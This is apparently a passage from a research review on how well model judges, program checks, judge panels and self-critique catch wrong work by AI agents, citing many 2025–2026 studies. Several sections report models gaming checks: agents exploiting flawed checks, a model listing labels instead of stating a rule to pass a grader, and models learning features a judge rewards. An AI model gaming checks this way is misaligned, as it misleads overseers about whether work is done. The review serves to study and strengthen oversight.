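| GLM-4-Flash | 4 of 48 | 29 of 44 |

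Qwen-Turbo and GLM-4-Flash, which completed about one run in ten, account for 54 of the 83 rejections. The two DeepSeek models, which completed more than 60%, rejected only 8 of their 34 wrong runs, or 24%. That 24% is probably a better guide than 61% for a team that has a capable agent check itself this way, though it is based on few runs. The data don't show whether the stronger agents' mistakes were harder to detect or those models judged more leniently.

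The same judge also ran in a fuller harness with planning, memory and repair. Of the 91 wrong runs there, 27 never ended normally and so never reached the judge. It rejected 38 of the other 64 (59%), close to the 63% (83 of 131) for the simpler harness. Measured against all 91 wrong runs, its rejection rate was 42%.

A small airline pilot, with five models and six tasks, had the same detection rate but a much higher false rejection rate. The judge rejected 25 of 41 wrong runs (61%) and 7 of 17 correct ones (41%). With only 17 correct runs, a simple 95% interval for the false rejection rate runs from 22% to 64%. If these rates are taken at face value, an approval in the airline pilot multiplied the odds that a run was correct by only 1.5, compared with 2.1 in retail.

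### Model judges and program checks on the same work

A judge that reads only the end of a conversation cannot know whether a refund was issued. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could query a service's data as it stood before and after the agent's work, using up to 12 model calls per verdict. Its 97 tasks use copies of four web services: the issue tracker Linear, the messaging service Slack, the file store Box and a calendar. The paper compared these judges with program checks that the same model, DeepSeek Flash, had written in advance, also with up to 12 calls.

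One comparison tested a judge and program checks on 36 correct results and 99 wrong ones from 36 tasks, with each method giving two verdicts per result. The researchers made the wrong results by altering correct ones so that a collection contained an error, such as a missing required file. The judge approved 31.7% of the wrong results, compared with 3.5% for the program checks. The judge was more accurate on correct results, approving 98.6% of them, while the program checks approved 77.8%.

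An approval from a program check is stronger evidence that work is correct than an approval from the judge. It multiplies the odds that the work is correct by about 22, compared with about 3 for the judge. If half of all attempts were correct, 96% of the programs' approvals would be right, compared with 76% of the judge's. However, the programs would also reject more than a fifth of correct work, an error the judge makes less often.

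This result holds for faults in collections, which are easy to overlook when reading through data, but not for failures in general. Ning and colleagues also tested both methods on 556 results that agents had actually produced, 452 of them correct. The judge, which had access to the data, reached a balanced accuracy of 99.0%, and the program checks reached 92.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work approved and the share of wrong work rejected, so the judge's two error rates add up to only two percentage points.

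Most of the program checks' false rejections occurred because the programs defined a correct answer too narrowly. Ning and colleagues examined 149 of them, from 22 programs. In 109, the check failed because of an identifier or the way a value was represented. In 16, the program tied the task to the wrong object or condition, and in nine it required something to stay unchanged although the task did not. The rest came from exact-match rules and from permitted alternatives that the program did not cover.

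Program checks can also fail when a team reuses them with different starting data. One task asks the agent to assign garden plot B3 to a new person and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" when a model wrote one of the checks, and the model hard-coded the word into the program. When the researchers later ran the same task with a plot that started as "Dormant", the program rejected agents that correctly left the status unchanged and accepted a result that had wrongly changed it to "Active".

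Such errors were uncommon. Ning and colleagues collected 96 programs from each of two models and tested them before and after changing the data that determined the right answer. The number of programs that judged every test result correctly fell from 89 to 83 for DeepSeek Flash and from 83 to 81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Generated checks that reject everything

Models other than DeepSeek also generate strict programs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a program check for each of 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. The models received the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, but no reference solution. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 prepared pieces of work. Of these, 1,566 were correct, including unusual but valid solutions, and 3,427 were wrong, including deliberate attempts to fool a check.

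Every model's programs were better at rejecting wrong work (79.2–96.3%, depending on the model) than at accepting correct work (21.1–70.2%). GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of wrong work and accepting 67.4% of correct work. Programs did best when they only had to inspect tool calls, where they accepted 79.2% of correct work on average across models. They accepted 40.2% when judging code changes and 27.7% when judging interactions or the state an agent left behind, as is usually needed in customer service.

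Most false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt they checked for their task, right or wrong, rather than from programs that occasionally rejected a good one. In the detailed records of nine models, such programs caused 87.9–96.0% of all false rejections. In a separate batch of checks by GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything, depending on the settings.

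For a gated loop, the concentration of false rejections in certain checks matters more than their average rate. If every check rejected a third of correct attempts at random, an extra attempt or two would usually make up for it. But if a third of the checks can never approve anything, the loop always ends without a result on those tasks, however many times the agent retries. Such checks also inflate the detection rate, because they reject every incorrect attempt too.

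A single correct solution is enough to expose a check of this kind, but whoever writes a check in advance often doesn't have one. Yin and colleagues examined how GPT-6 Astra's own testing had missed the faults in 16 checks it wrote. In eight cases, the model submitted the check without ever having seen it approve a complete solution. In the other eight, the model had tested only solutions of the form that the check already allowed.

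One check for a retail task had to find three office items in an order. Its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. Another check, for a banking task, used a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless look-up, so it rejected every correct solution that used the look-up. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common each cause is.

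### Official checks err the other way

Better instructions to the model reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing program checks. The system gives the model an exact description of the evidence available to the check, a searchable library of domain rules, and nine principles, such as judging outcomes rather than how an agent reached them. With GLM-5.2, the resulting checks agreed with the official verdicts more closely than checks written by seven general-purpose agent programs on all four benchmarks that score work by running it.

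Even so, on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the Veritas checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Checks from the seven other programs accepted 30–42%, partly because some of those programs failed to deliver a working check and the study counts a missing verdict as an error. Veritas left only 7 of 189 pieces of work without a verdict, so missing verdicts explain little of its low acceptance rate. Its checks were much better at rejecting wrong work, turning down 97% of attempts that had done nothing and 89% of results that the researchers had cut short or corrupted.

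Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tested the official checks that come with six benchmarks, and most of the defects they found made the checks too lenient rather than too strict. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 official checks gave full marks to a reference solution after the researchers had removed part of it. On Agents' Last Exam, 158 suspected defects remained after an independent review. Of these, 91 made the check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. While assembling their own benchmark, Yin and colleagues discarded all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

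The contrast probably arises because people who write official checks usually have a reference solution to test them on. A check that is too strict rejects that solution, which exposes the mistake, but a check that omits a requirement still accepts it. A model that writes a check without a solution can't detect excessive strictness this way.

The official check for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, did not fit the pattern. It relies on a model judge for all 500 tasks. The judge rejected a correct but reworded answer on 47 tasks, and it changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given exactly the same input twice. Some of the false rejections and false acceptances in any single test of a model judge may therefore be due to chance.

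Lenient official checks also make the ground truth in other studies less reliable. In tau2-bench, Zhang, Bai and colleagues found 33 airline and banking tasks on which the official check accepted at least one near miss, such as a run that skipped one required step. On another 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. If the six tasks of the airline pilot include any of these, the judge may have been right about some of the seven "correct" runs it rejected.

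### Why removing the validator proves less

Many papers on agent systems don't report the validator's verdicts. Instead, they report an ablation, which measures how far the benchmark score falls when the validator is removed. This is weaker evidence, because removing a validator usually removes other things too, and those may account for some of the drop.

*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates whole software projects from one programming language to another, tested on 118 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent translates, a second validates the translation and reports failures, and the two alternate for up to five rounds. The full system passed 86.5% of the developers' tests. Without the validating agent, the pass rate was 30.3 percentage points lower.

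That is a large effect, but besides approving or rejecting translations, the validating agent runs the translated tests, writes new tests for code they do not reach, and diagnoses failures, all in its own context. Without it, the translating agent also had to do the testing, in a single context that filled up. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop.

Two other ablations in the paper support this reading. Removing the agent that plans the translation lowered performance by 25.3 points, and removing the one that analyses the original project lowered it by 22.7, although neither agent judges the finished translation. Removing any specialist seems to hurt this system badly. Each experiment was run only once, and the paper does not report how often the validating agent approved a faulty translation.

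*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) presents a system that builds data-processing pipelines. The system tests each piece of generated code on 10 rows of data, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on the full dataset. When a test fails, the model reads the error message and rewrites the code, up to three times by default. Removing these tests would also remove the error messages and the rewrites.

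Khurana reports that ablations confirm the value of the system's mechanisms, but they cover only a handful of selected tasks, compared with 556 in the main evaluation. In repeated runs, only 78% of tasks had the same outcome every time, so chance alone can produce or hide a difference of a task or two.

An ablation that measures only success rate can also make a useful validator look worthless. In the retail study, the final check ran after the work was over, so it could not change how many runs were correct. The success rate was 40.2% with the check and 37.9% without it, but this difference does not reflect the 83 wrong runs the check stopped. Another version of that harness evaluated and repaired the work along the way. Its success rate was 36.2%, no better than that of the version without the final check.

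A fairer test gives the agent without a validator the same chance to continue. Ning and colleagues did this with 44 runs from 22 groups of related tasks. They restarted each run from two points, after the agent's first change to the data and after it had finished, which gave 88 starting points. In one version, a program checked the work and accepted or rejected it, and after a rejection the agent learned only that its work had been rejected. In another version, without a validator, the harness told the agent twice to continue checking and completing the request and to preserve valid work.

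The version without a validator ended with a correct result in 84 of the 88 cases, compared with 66 for the version with the program check. The check withheld 17 results, 13 of which were correct. A model judge did better than the program check, delivering 41 correct results from the 44 early starting points, compared with 33 for the program check and 42 for the plain instruction to continue.

A rejection could make correct work wrong. In one case, the agent had assigned two issues to the right team, but the check rejected the assignment because it still used a team from older data. The agent then moved the issues to that team, and the check passed.

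The validator had few errors to catch on these tasks, since 42 of the 44 finished runs were already correct, and its feedback was as uninformative as possible. On tasks where agents often fail, a validator that explains its reasons might well beat a plain instruction to continue. But here, an ablation comparing the gated loop with a single attempt from the early starting points would have made the validator seem responsible for a large gain, when the agent could achieve most of that gain by continuing without it.

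### Detection and false rejection by setting

| Setting | Validator | Wrong work rejected | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service (Zhang and colleagues) | Model judge, last eight messages only | 61% (83 of 137) | 17% (16 of 92) |
| Airline service (Zhang and colleagues) | Model judge, last eight messages only | 61% (25 of 41) | 41% (7 of 17) |
| Web services, faults in collections (Ning and colleagues) | Model judge with access to the data | 68.3% | 1.4% |
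| Web services, faults in collections (Ning and colleagues) | Program checks by DeepSeek Flash | 96.5% | 22.2% |
| Six agent benchmarks (Yin and colleagues) | Program checks by 19 models | 79.2–96.3% | 29.8–78.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (Zhang, Bai and colleagues) | Program checks by Veritas with GLM-5.2 | 97% of empty attempts, 89% of damaged results | 55% |

The rows don't form a ranking because the wrong work differs between them. In the two customer-service rows, it comes from real agent failures, many of which end with a confident message. In the other rows, researchers constructed most or all of it. Some of these constructed results are trivial to reject, such as an attempt that did nothing, while others are easy to miss, such as one with a single missing file. The choice of wrong examples alone can therefore raise or lower a validator's detection rate by tens of percentage points.

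The studies also calculate their rates differently. In the last two rows, a check that crashed or returned no verdict counts as a validator error, whether the work was correct or wrong. In the rows for web services, a wrong result counts as rejected whenever the validator did not approve it, even if the program failed to run. The customer-service rates pool all runs, so models and tasks with more runs have more weight, whereas Yin and colleagues weight every task equally.

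Only the two rows for web services show different validators checking the same work. They allow a comparison of a model judge with program checks, but only for one model and one kind of fault.

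## Why do validators approve wrong answers?

Validators approve wrong answers for several reasons, so knowing a validator's false acceptance rate is not enough to lower it. The validator may lack a fact that would expose the error, or several judges may all miss the same mistake. A judge may also approve too readily, or a check may test a property that wrong work can also have. A more capable judge helps with only some of these.

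### The validator reads the same misleading text

A validator that sees only what the agent saw cannot tell when information is missing. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied this problem in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 historical documents. The assistant's search tools worked correctly, but there were faults in their formatters, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads.

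One tool searches an archive by date and returns at most 20 documents. The archive holds 4,772 documents for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent can't see the database or the tool's code, so it may well tell the user that the archive has 20 documents from that year. A validator that compares this answer with the tool's output finds the same number and approves.

Jeffries found four types of defect:

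- Scope: a search within a document covered only the first million characters, but when it found nothing, the output read "Searched the FULL text". In seven documents, at least one word occurred only beyond that point.
- Completeness: the output gave the number of documents the tool had fetched, as in the 1920 example, and omitted the number that matched.
- Uncertainty: the tool estimated a page number from the position of a match in the text, but an early version of the output presented the estimate as a definite page.
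- Provenance: documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the output did not show which one a number belonged to. All but two of the document numbers were also the numbers of unrelated scans, and an agent had once cited the wrong item to a user as a result.

Jeffries built ten test cases for each type and wrote two versions of the tool's output for every case, one misleading and one clear. The clear version for 1920 began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". The underlying search result was the same in both. Three agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered a question from each version five times.

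To test the validators, Jeffries wrote one false answer per case, for instance that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three model judges then assessed that answer against each version of the output.

| Defect | Agents' answers with a false or unsupported claim: misleading wording | Clear wording | False answers approved by validators: misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
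| Scope | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three types, the validators approved the false answer all 90 times under the misleading wording and 0 times out of 90 under the clear wording. Only the wording had changed, so it caused the difference. The validators also approved 92–95% of the false answers that agents had actually written from the misleading output for these types.

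The clear versions added the missing facts, but some also contained instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent from the document. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole rewording, not just of the added facts. It also started from defects Jeffries already knew about, so it doesn't show how common such defects are in other systems.

A validator that approves "exactly 20" is arguably doing its job. Its instructions were to check whether the tool's output supported every claim in the answer, and the output read "Found 20". Jeffries tested how much this mattered with 46 false answers that agents had written about scope and completeness. Two judges assessed each answer under every combination of two questions and two levels of evidence. The table shows how often they approved.

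| Question to the validator | Tool output only | Tool output plus the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% (88 of 92) | 61% (56 of 92) |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% (90 of 92) | 0% (0 of 92) |

Asking validators whether an answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported, made no difference when they lacked the facts. Giving them the facts but still asking about support helped only partly, probably because a validator asked about support can reasonably ignore anything the tool did not return. Making both changes removed every false acceptance in this sample. However, Jeffries reports verdicts only on false answers, so the study does not show how many correct answers the stricter setup would reject.

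Clear wording barely helped with provenance. In these cases, the user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number, so the right answer was that no scan number was available. Agents said so in only 7 of 120 answers, even when the output labelled the number as belonging to a document. This correction only changed "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]", whereas the corrections for scope and uncertainty spelled out the limitation and what to do about it. Jeffries concludes that identifiers need enforcement in code. For example, a scan viewer could refuse a document number instead of opening an unrelated scan.

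The main remedy is to repair the formatters. Jeffries wrote a short prompt for a coding agent to compare each tool's output with what the code did. On an older copy of the archive system, the agent found both known defects that were still live and 12 others that Jeffries had not catalogued. It also found misleading output in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. The OpenClaw maintainers have merged a fix. Jeffries knew about the archive system's defects when writing the prompt, so the result there is weaker evidence that the prompt works than the results on OpenClaw and Hermes.

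Another remedy is to let the validator collect its own evidence, like the judges in AgentProofBench that could query a service's data. This works only if the validator gets the data by a different route than the agent did, because the same search tool would return the same "Found 20 document(s)".

Evidence can also be missing because the agent never looked for it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied ReAct agents that diagnose computer outages from logs and other records. In many failed diagnoses, the decisive data existed but the agent never fetched it. Agents rarely ignored such data once it was in their context. A validator that reads only the agent's transcript would receive a sensible argument based on incomplete evidence, and to detect the gap it would have to identify what else the agent should have examined.

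### Judges miss the same errors

When a single judge is unreliable, a majority vote among several works well if they make different mistakes, but it mostly repeats any mistakes they share.

Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using data released in 2025. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a third were approved by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge approved a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, only about 15% of wrong answers would get six or more approvals.

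A vote can even lower the precision of approval. In an example adapted from Iyengar, an agent produces 100 answers, 40 correct and 60 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 36 contain a plausible mistake, which each judge misses 75% of the time, and 24 contain an obvious mistake, which each judge misses 5% of the time. All judges approve the same 36 correct answers and reject the other four correct ones.

| Judges voting | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Precision of approval |
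|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 28.2 | 56% |
| 3 | 36 | 30.5 | 54% |
| 9 | 36 | 34.2 | 51% |
| Very many | 36 | 36 | 50% |

A vote makes each answer more likely to get the verdict that most judges would give. Here it removes approvals of obvious mistakes, but there was only about one. It also raises the chance of missing a plausible mistake from 75% to nearly 100%. Verdicts on correct answers don't improve, because the judges already agreed on them.

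Accepting more wrong answers doesn't necessarily lower precision, because the vote may also accept more correct ones. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of approving any given correct answer, one judge approves 24 of the 40 correct answers on average, and a very large panel approves all 40. Wrong approvals still rise from 28.2 to 36, but precision rises from 46% to 53%.

The general condition follows from the odds rule described earlier, by which an approval multiplies the odds that work is correct by *t*/*f*. Let *t*₁ and *f*₁ be the shares of correct and wrong work that one judge approves, and *t*ₖ and *f*ₖ the shares that a majority of *k* judges approves. For a given task, the vote lowers precision exactly when

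```
f_k / f_1  >  t_k / t_1
```

In words, it lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

Iyengar compared one judge call with a majority of nine calls, each to a judge picked at random from the eight. On MATH-500, the vote met the condition, raising the approval of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the approval of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The eight extra calls had little practical effect. The vote lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and the share of problems with a correct final answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

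On GPQA, the vote did not meet the condition. It cut approval of wrong answers by a quarter and raised approval of correct answers by 7%. Final success rose by 1.2 points when the system chose among 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points when it chose among 64. The same panel can therefore help on one kind of task but not on another, and only labelled examples show which tasks it helps on.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of LLM judges contains. Nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators.

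A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)
```

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine independent judges, and if it is 1, they count as one. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6, and the first five provided 90% of what all nine did.

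All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would be right roughly 94% of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

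Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous because Kohli deliberately included equal numbers of pairs on which the human annotators disagreed and agreed. This could exaggerate the correlation, since the judges may all settle on the same defensible reading of an ambiguous pair. But the panel was no more independent on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses. The nine judges counted as 2.0 independent judges on that test. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Kohli cites, studied more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

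Better ways of combining the votes do not solve the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues (2025) report more success with a method that models the correlation between judges, which cut the error of combined verdicts by up to 25%. A team with labelled examples can more simply find its best judge and use that one alone.

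Pairing a model judge with a program check is more promising than adding another model judge, because the program check's errors have different causes. How plausible an argument sounds does not affect a test suite's result. The suite can still omit the case that matters, but there is no particular reason a model judge would overlook the same case. None of these panel studies tested this pairing. Judges from the agent's own model family may also favor its answers, a bias called self-preference that is separate from the errors unrelated models share.

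### Judges lean towards approval

A validator leans towards approval if its false acceptance rate is higher than its false rejection rate. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of validators whose verdicts serve as rewards in language model training. They conclude that model judges usually lean towards approval, while programs that compare an answer with a reference usually lean towards rejection.

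On MATH-500, one model judge approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based program on the same benchmark approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi take these figures from Cai and colleagues, who proposed ways to correct for such errors in training. The judges in Iyengar's data were more lenient. One picked at random approved 51% of wrong answers and rejected 7% of correct ones.

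The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) had a weak judge apply rubrics to medical and scientific answers and compared its verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%. For the scientific criteria, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The panel may share some of the weak judge's errors, in which case the true rates would be higher.

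Not every model tends to approve answers. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, which gives each answer a score instead of a verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi, it approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in this test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

This strict scorer would be the better validator in a gated loop if its error rates stayed the same there. If 40% of attempts were correct, 95% of the answers the scorer approved would be correct, compared with 62% for the judge with the 33.6% false acceptance rate. The scorer would approve about one attempt in four and the judge about one in two, so a loop using the scorer would need roughly twice as many attempts per approved answer.

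How much a scorer favors a stronger model's wrong answers depends partly on the score required for approval, which the designer can change. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers from a large and a small version of Llama 3.1. With one threshold for both versions, 16 of the reward models approved the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then approved the large model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. A team that switches to a stronger agent should therefore set the threshold again. A judge that returns only "approve" or "reject" has no threshold to adjust, but a designer can ask it for a score instead.

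Superficial features of the text can also sway a judge, as with the confident closing messages in Advani's study. Gupta and Joshi review several experiments in which features unrelated to correctness raised the approval rate, and note that larger judges are not reliably safer. This kind of error is more serious than random leniency because, in training, random errors mostly slow a model's learning, but a model that finds a feature the judge rewards can produce that feature instead of solving the task. An agent with a few retries has far less opportunity to find such a feature, though a judge's feedback could still steer its next draft towards what the judge tends to approve.

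Further training makes judges more resistant to misleading inputs, but not immune. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), also covered by the review, fine-tuned judges on inputs that had misled them. The average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42. But when the researchers searched for new inputs of the same kind, the fine-tuned judges still approved 9–31% of them. The experiment tested judges that reward a model during training, not judges that gate an agent's work.

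### The check tests the wrong thing

A check can also run as intended, with all the evidence it needs, and approve wrong work because it tests something other than what the task requires. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a chess program written by ChatDev, a system in which several agents act as the staff of a software company. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but none of them tested it against the rules of chess, and it failed in use.

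Cemri and colleagues examined runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the failures they labelled, and incorrect verification 9.1%. A single run can contain several failures, so these are not percentages of failed runs.

Jha and colleagues used the same taxonomy to label the runs of three models that diagnosed computer outages. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for the first model, 83% and 43% for the second, and 94% and 50% for the third. These agents had no separate validator, but they were instructed to test every hypothesis against evidence. Incorrect verification was clearly more common in failed runs, but it may not have caused all of those failures, since two of the models also made this error in about half of their successful runs.

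*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) divides verification failures more finely, into categories that include work that no agent checks again, reliance on a second source that no agent has checked, and problems that an agent detects but does not act on. A gated loop prevents the last kind, because the harness acts on every rejection. It does not help when the check omits the relevant requirement.

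Test suites have the same weakness, which gets worse as agents improve. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with a much larger set of tests that served as ground truth. The original tests approved 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false acceptance rate closely tracked the share of problems a model solved. Stronger models' programs probably handle ordinary inputs, so their remaining mistakes tend to involve unusual cases that the tests omit.

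Model judges can show a similar trend. Gupta and Joshi report a result by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which the share of wrong answers rejected by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. A validator's error rate measured on an older agent may therefore be far too low for a newer, stronger one.

Changing what the validator checks may help. Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev and raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 40.6%. The paper's main text attributes the gain to an added check of whether the program meets the overall objective, but an appendix describes a new workflow in which the agents continue until a reviewing agent approves their work. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from a better check and how much from the extra rounds of work.

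In some cases, the remedy is to test the property itself instead of a sign of it. Helff and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that requires a model to infer a logical rule from labelled examples. The check tested only whether the answer produced the right labels. Models trained with this check learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, a stricter check that also required the answer to work on a logically equivalent version of the task almost eliminated the gap between approved and real success. A list of labels fails the stricter check because it applies only to the original examples.

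Teams can also look for gaps in their existing checks. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Zhang (2026) that used 16 sample programs per task to predict which test suites would approve wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false acceptances. After Thaman (2026) tightened the checks in a set of tool-use tasks, agents exploited flaws in the checks in 0.8% of runs, down from 6.5%, with no drop in the share of tasks they completed.

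Repairs to validators also need testing. In an audit of coding tasks by Rajan (2026), also covered in the review, a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. Rajan then used a gated loop that ran each repair in an isolated container before accepting it. The loop fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60.

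## Is a separate checker better than an agent checking itself?

A checker can be separate from the agent in four senses, and many designs combine them:

- A new call: the harness asks the same model to check the work, with the agent's earlier steps still in its context.
- A fresh context: the model that checks receives the task and the result, but not the reasoning behind the result.
- A different model: another model does the checking.
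- Outside evidence: the verdict rests on something that no model wrote, such as a test result or the files on a disk.

Studies that compare self-checking with independent checking often change several things at once, so it can be hard to tell which change caused a gain.

### GPT-4 checking its own answers

After Reflexion and Self-Refine, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4's self-critique on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. One GPT-4 call wrote a plan, and a second call, which received only the problem and the plan, approved it or explained what was wrong. This loop ran for up to 15 rounds and solved 55 problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt. When VAL, a program that checks every move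 against the rules, replaced the second call, the loop solved 88.

Self-critique helped here, but much less than the program did. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts alone may explain part of the gain.

The self-critique loop ended with a wrong plan on 45 problems, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those plans (84%). This figure overstates how often GPT-4 approves a wrong plan in a single check, because the loop stops at the first approval and the count leaves out wrong plans that GPT-4 rejected along the way. When the same group later had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans, it approved 64 of the 345 wrong ones (19%).

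That later study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), added three tasks. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with disguised names. The last two columns of the table come from separate tests of GPT-4's verdicts.

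| Task | Single attempt | Loop with GPT-4 as validator | Loop with a program, pass or fail only | Correct work GPT-4 approved | Wrong work GPT-4 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

Self-critique lowered the results on three of the four tasks. In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected more than 95% of correct answers, and the agent then replaced them with worse ones until the rounds ran out. Leniency toward wrong answers was not the main reason for the lower results. In graph coloring, GPT-4 even approved a smaller share of correct answers than of wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, evidence that an answer was wrong.

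The program's advantage came mainly from its reliable verdicts. Stechly and colleagues also tried repeating the original question, without feedback, until the program approved an answer. With up to 15 tries, the model solved 28% of the problems in Game of 24, 40% in graph coloring, 68% in Blocksworld and 9% in Mystery Blocksworld. These results were close to or better than those with pass-or-fail feedback.

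In both studies, GPT-4 judged each answer in a separate query and was still an unreliable validator. Neither study tested a model rereading its own long conversation.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) studied two rounds of self-correction on school mathematics, common-sense questions and HotpotQA. According to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), the models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and trying could make their answers worse.

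### Does it help to hide the agent's reasoning?

A model may miss an error simply because the error appears in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and kept everything else the same. The paper defines the blind spot as

```
blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's own / success when it is the user's)
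```

where success means reaching the right answer despite the error. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. If such a model recovered from 80 out of 100 errors in the user's message, it would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without starting a new context, removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary fine-tuning examples contain almost no self-corrections, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Current reasoning models may therefore have a smaller blind spot.

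The researchers had planted these errors, and some were trivial, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. Tsui also moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Presenting a model's work as someone else's helps, but it leaves most natural errors undetected.

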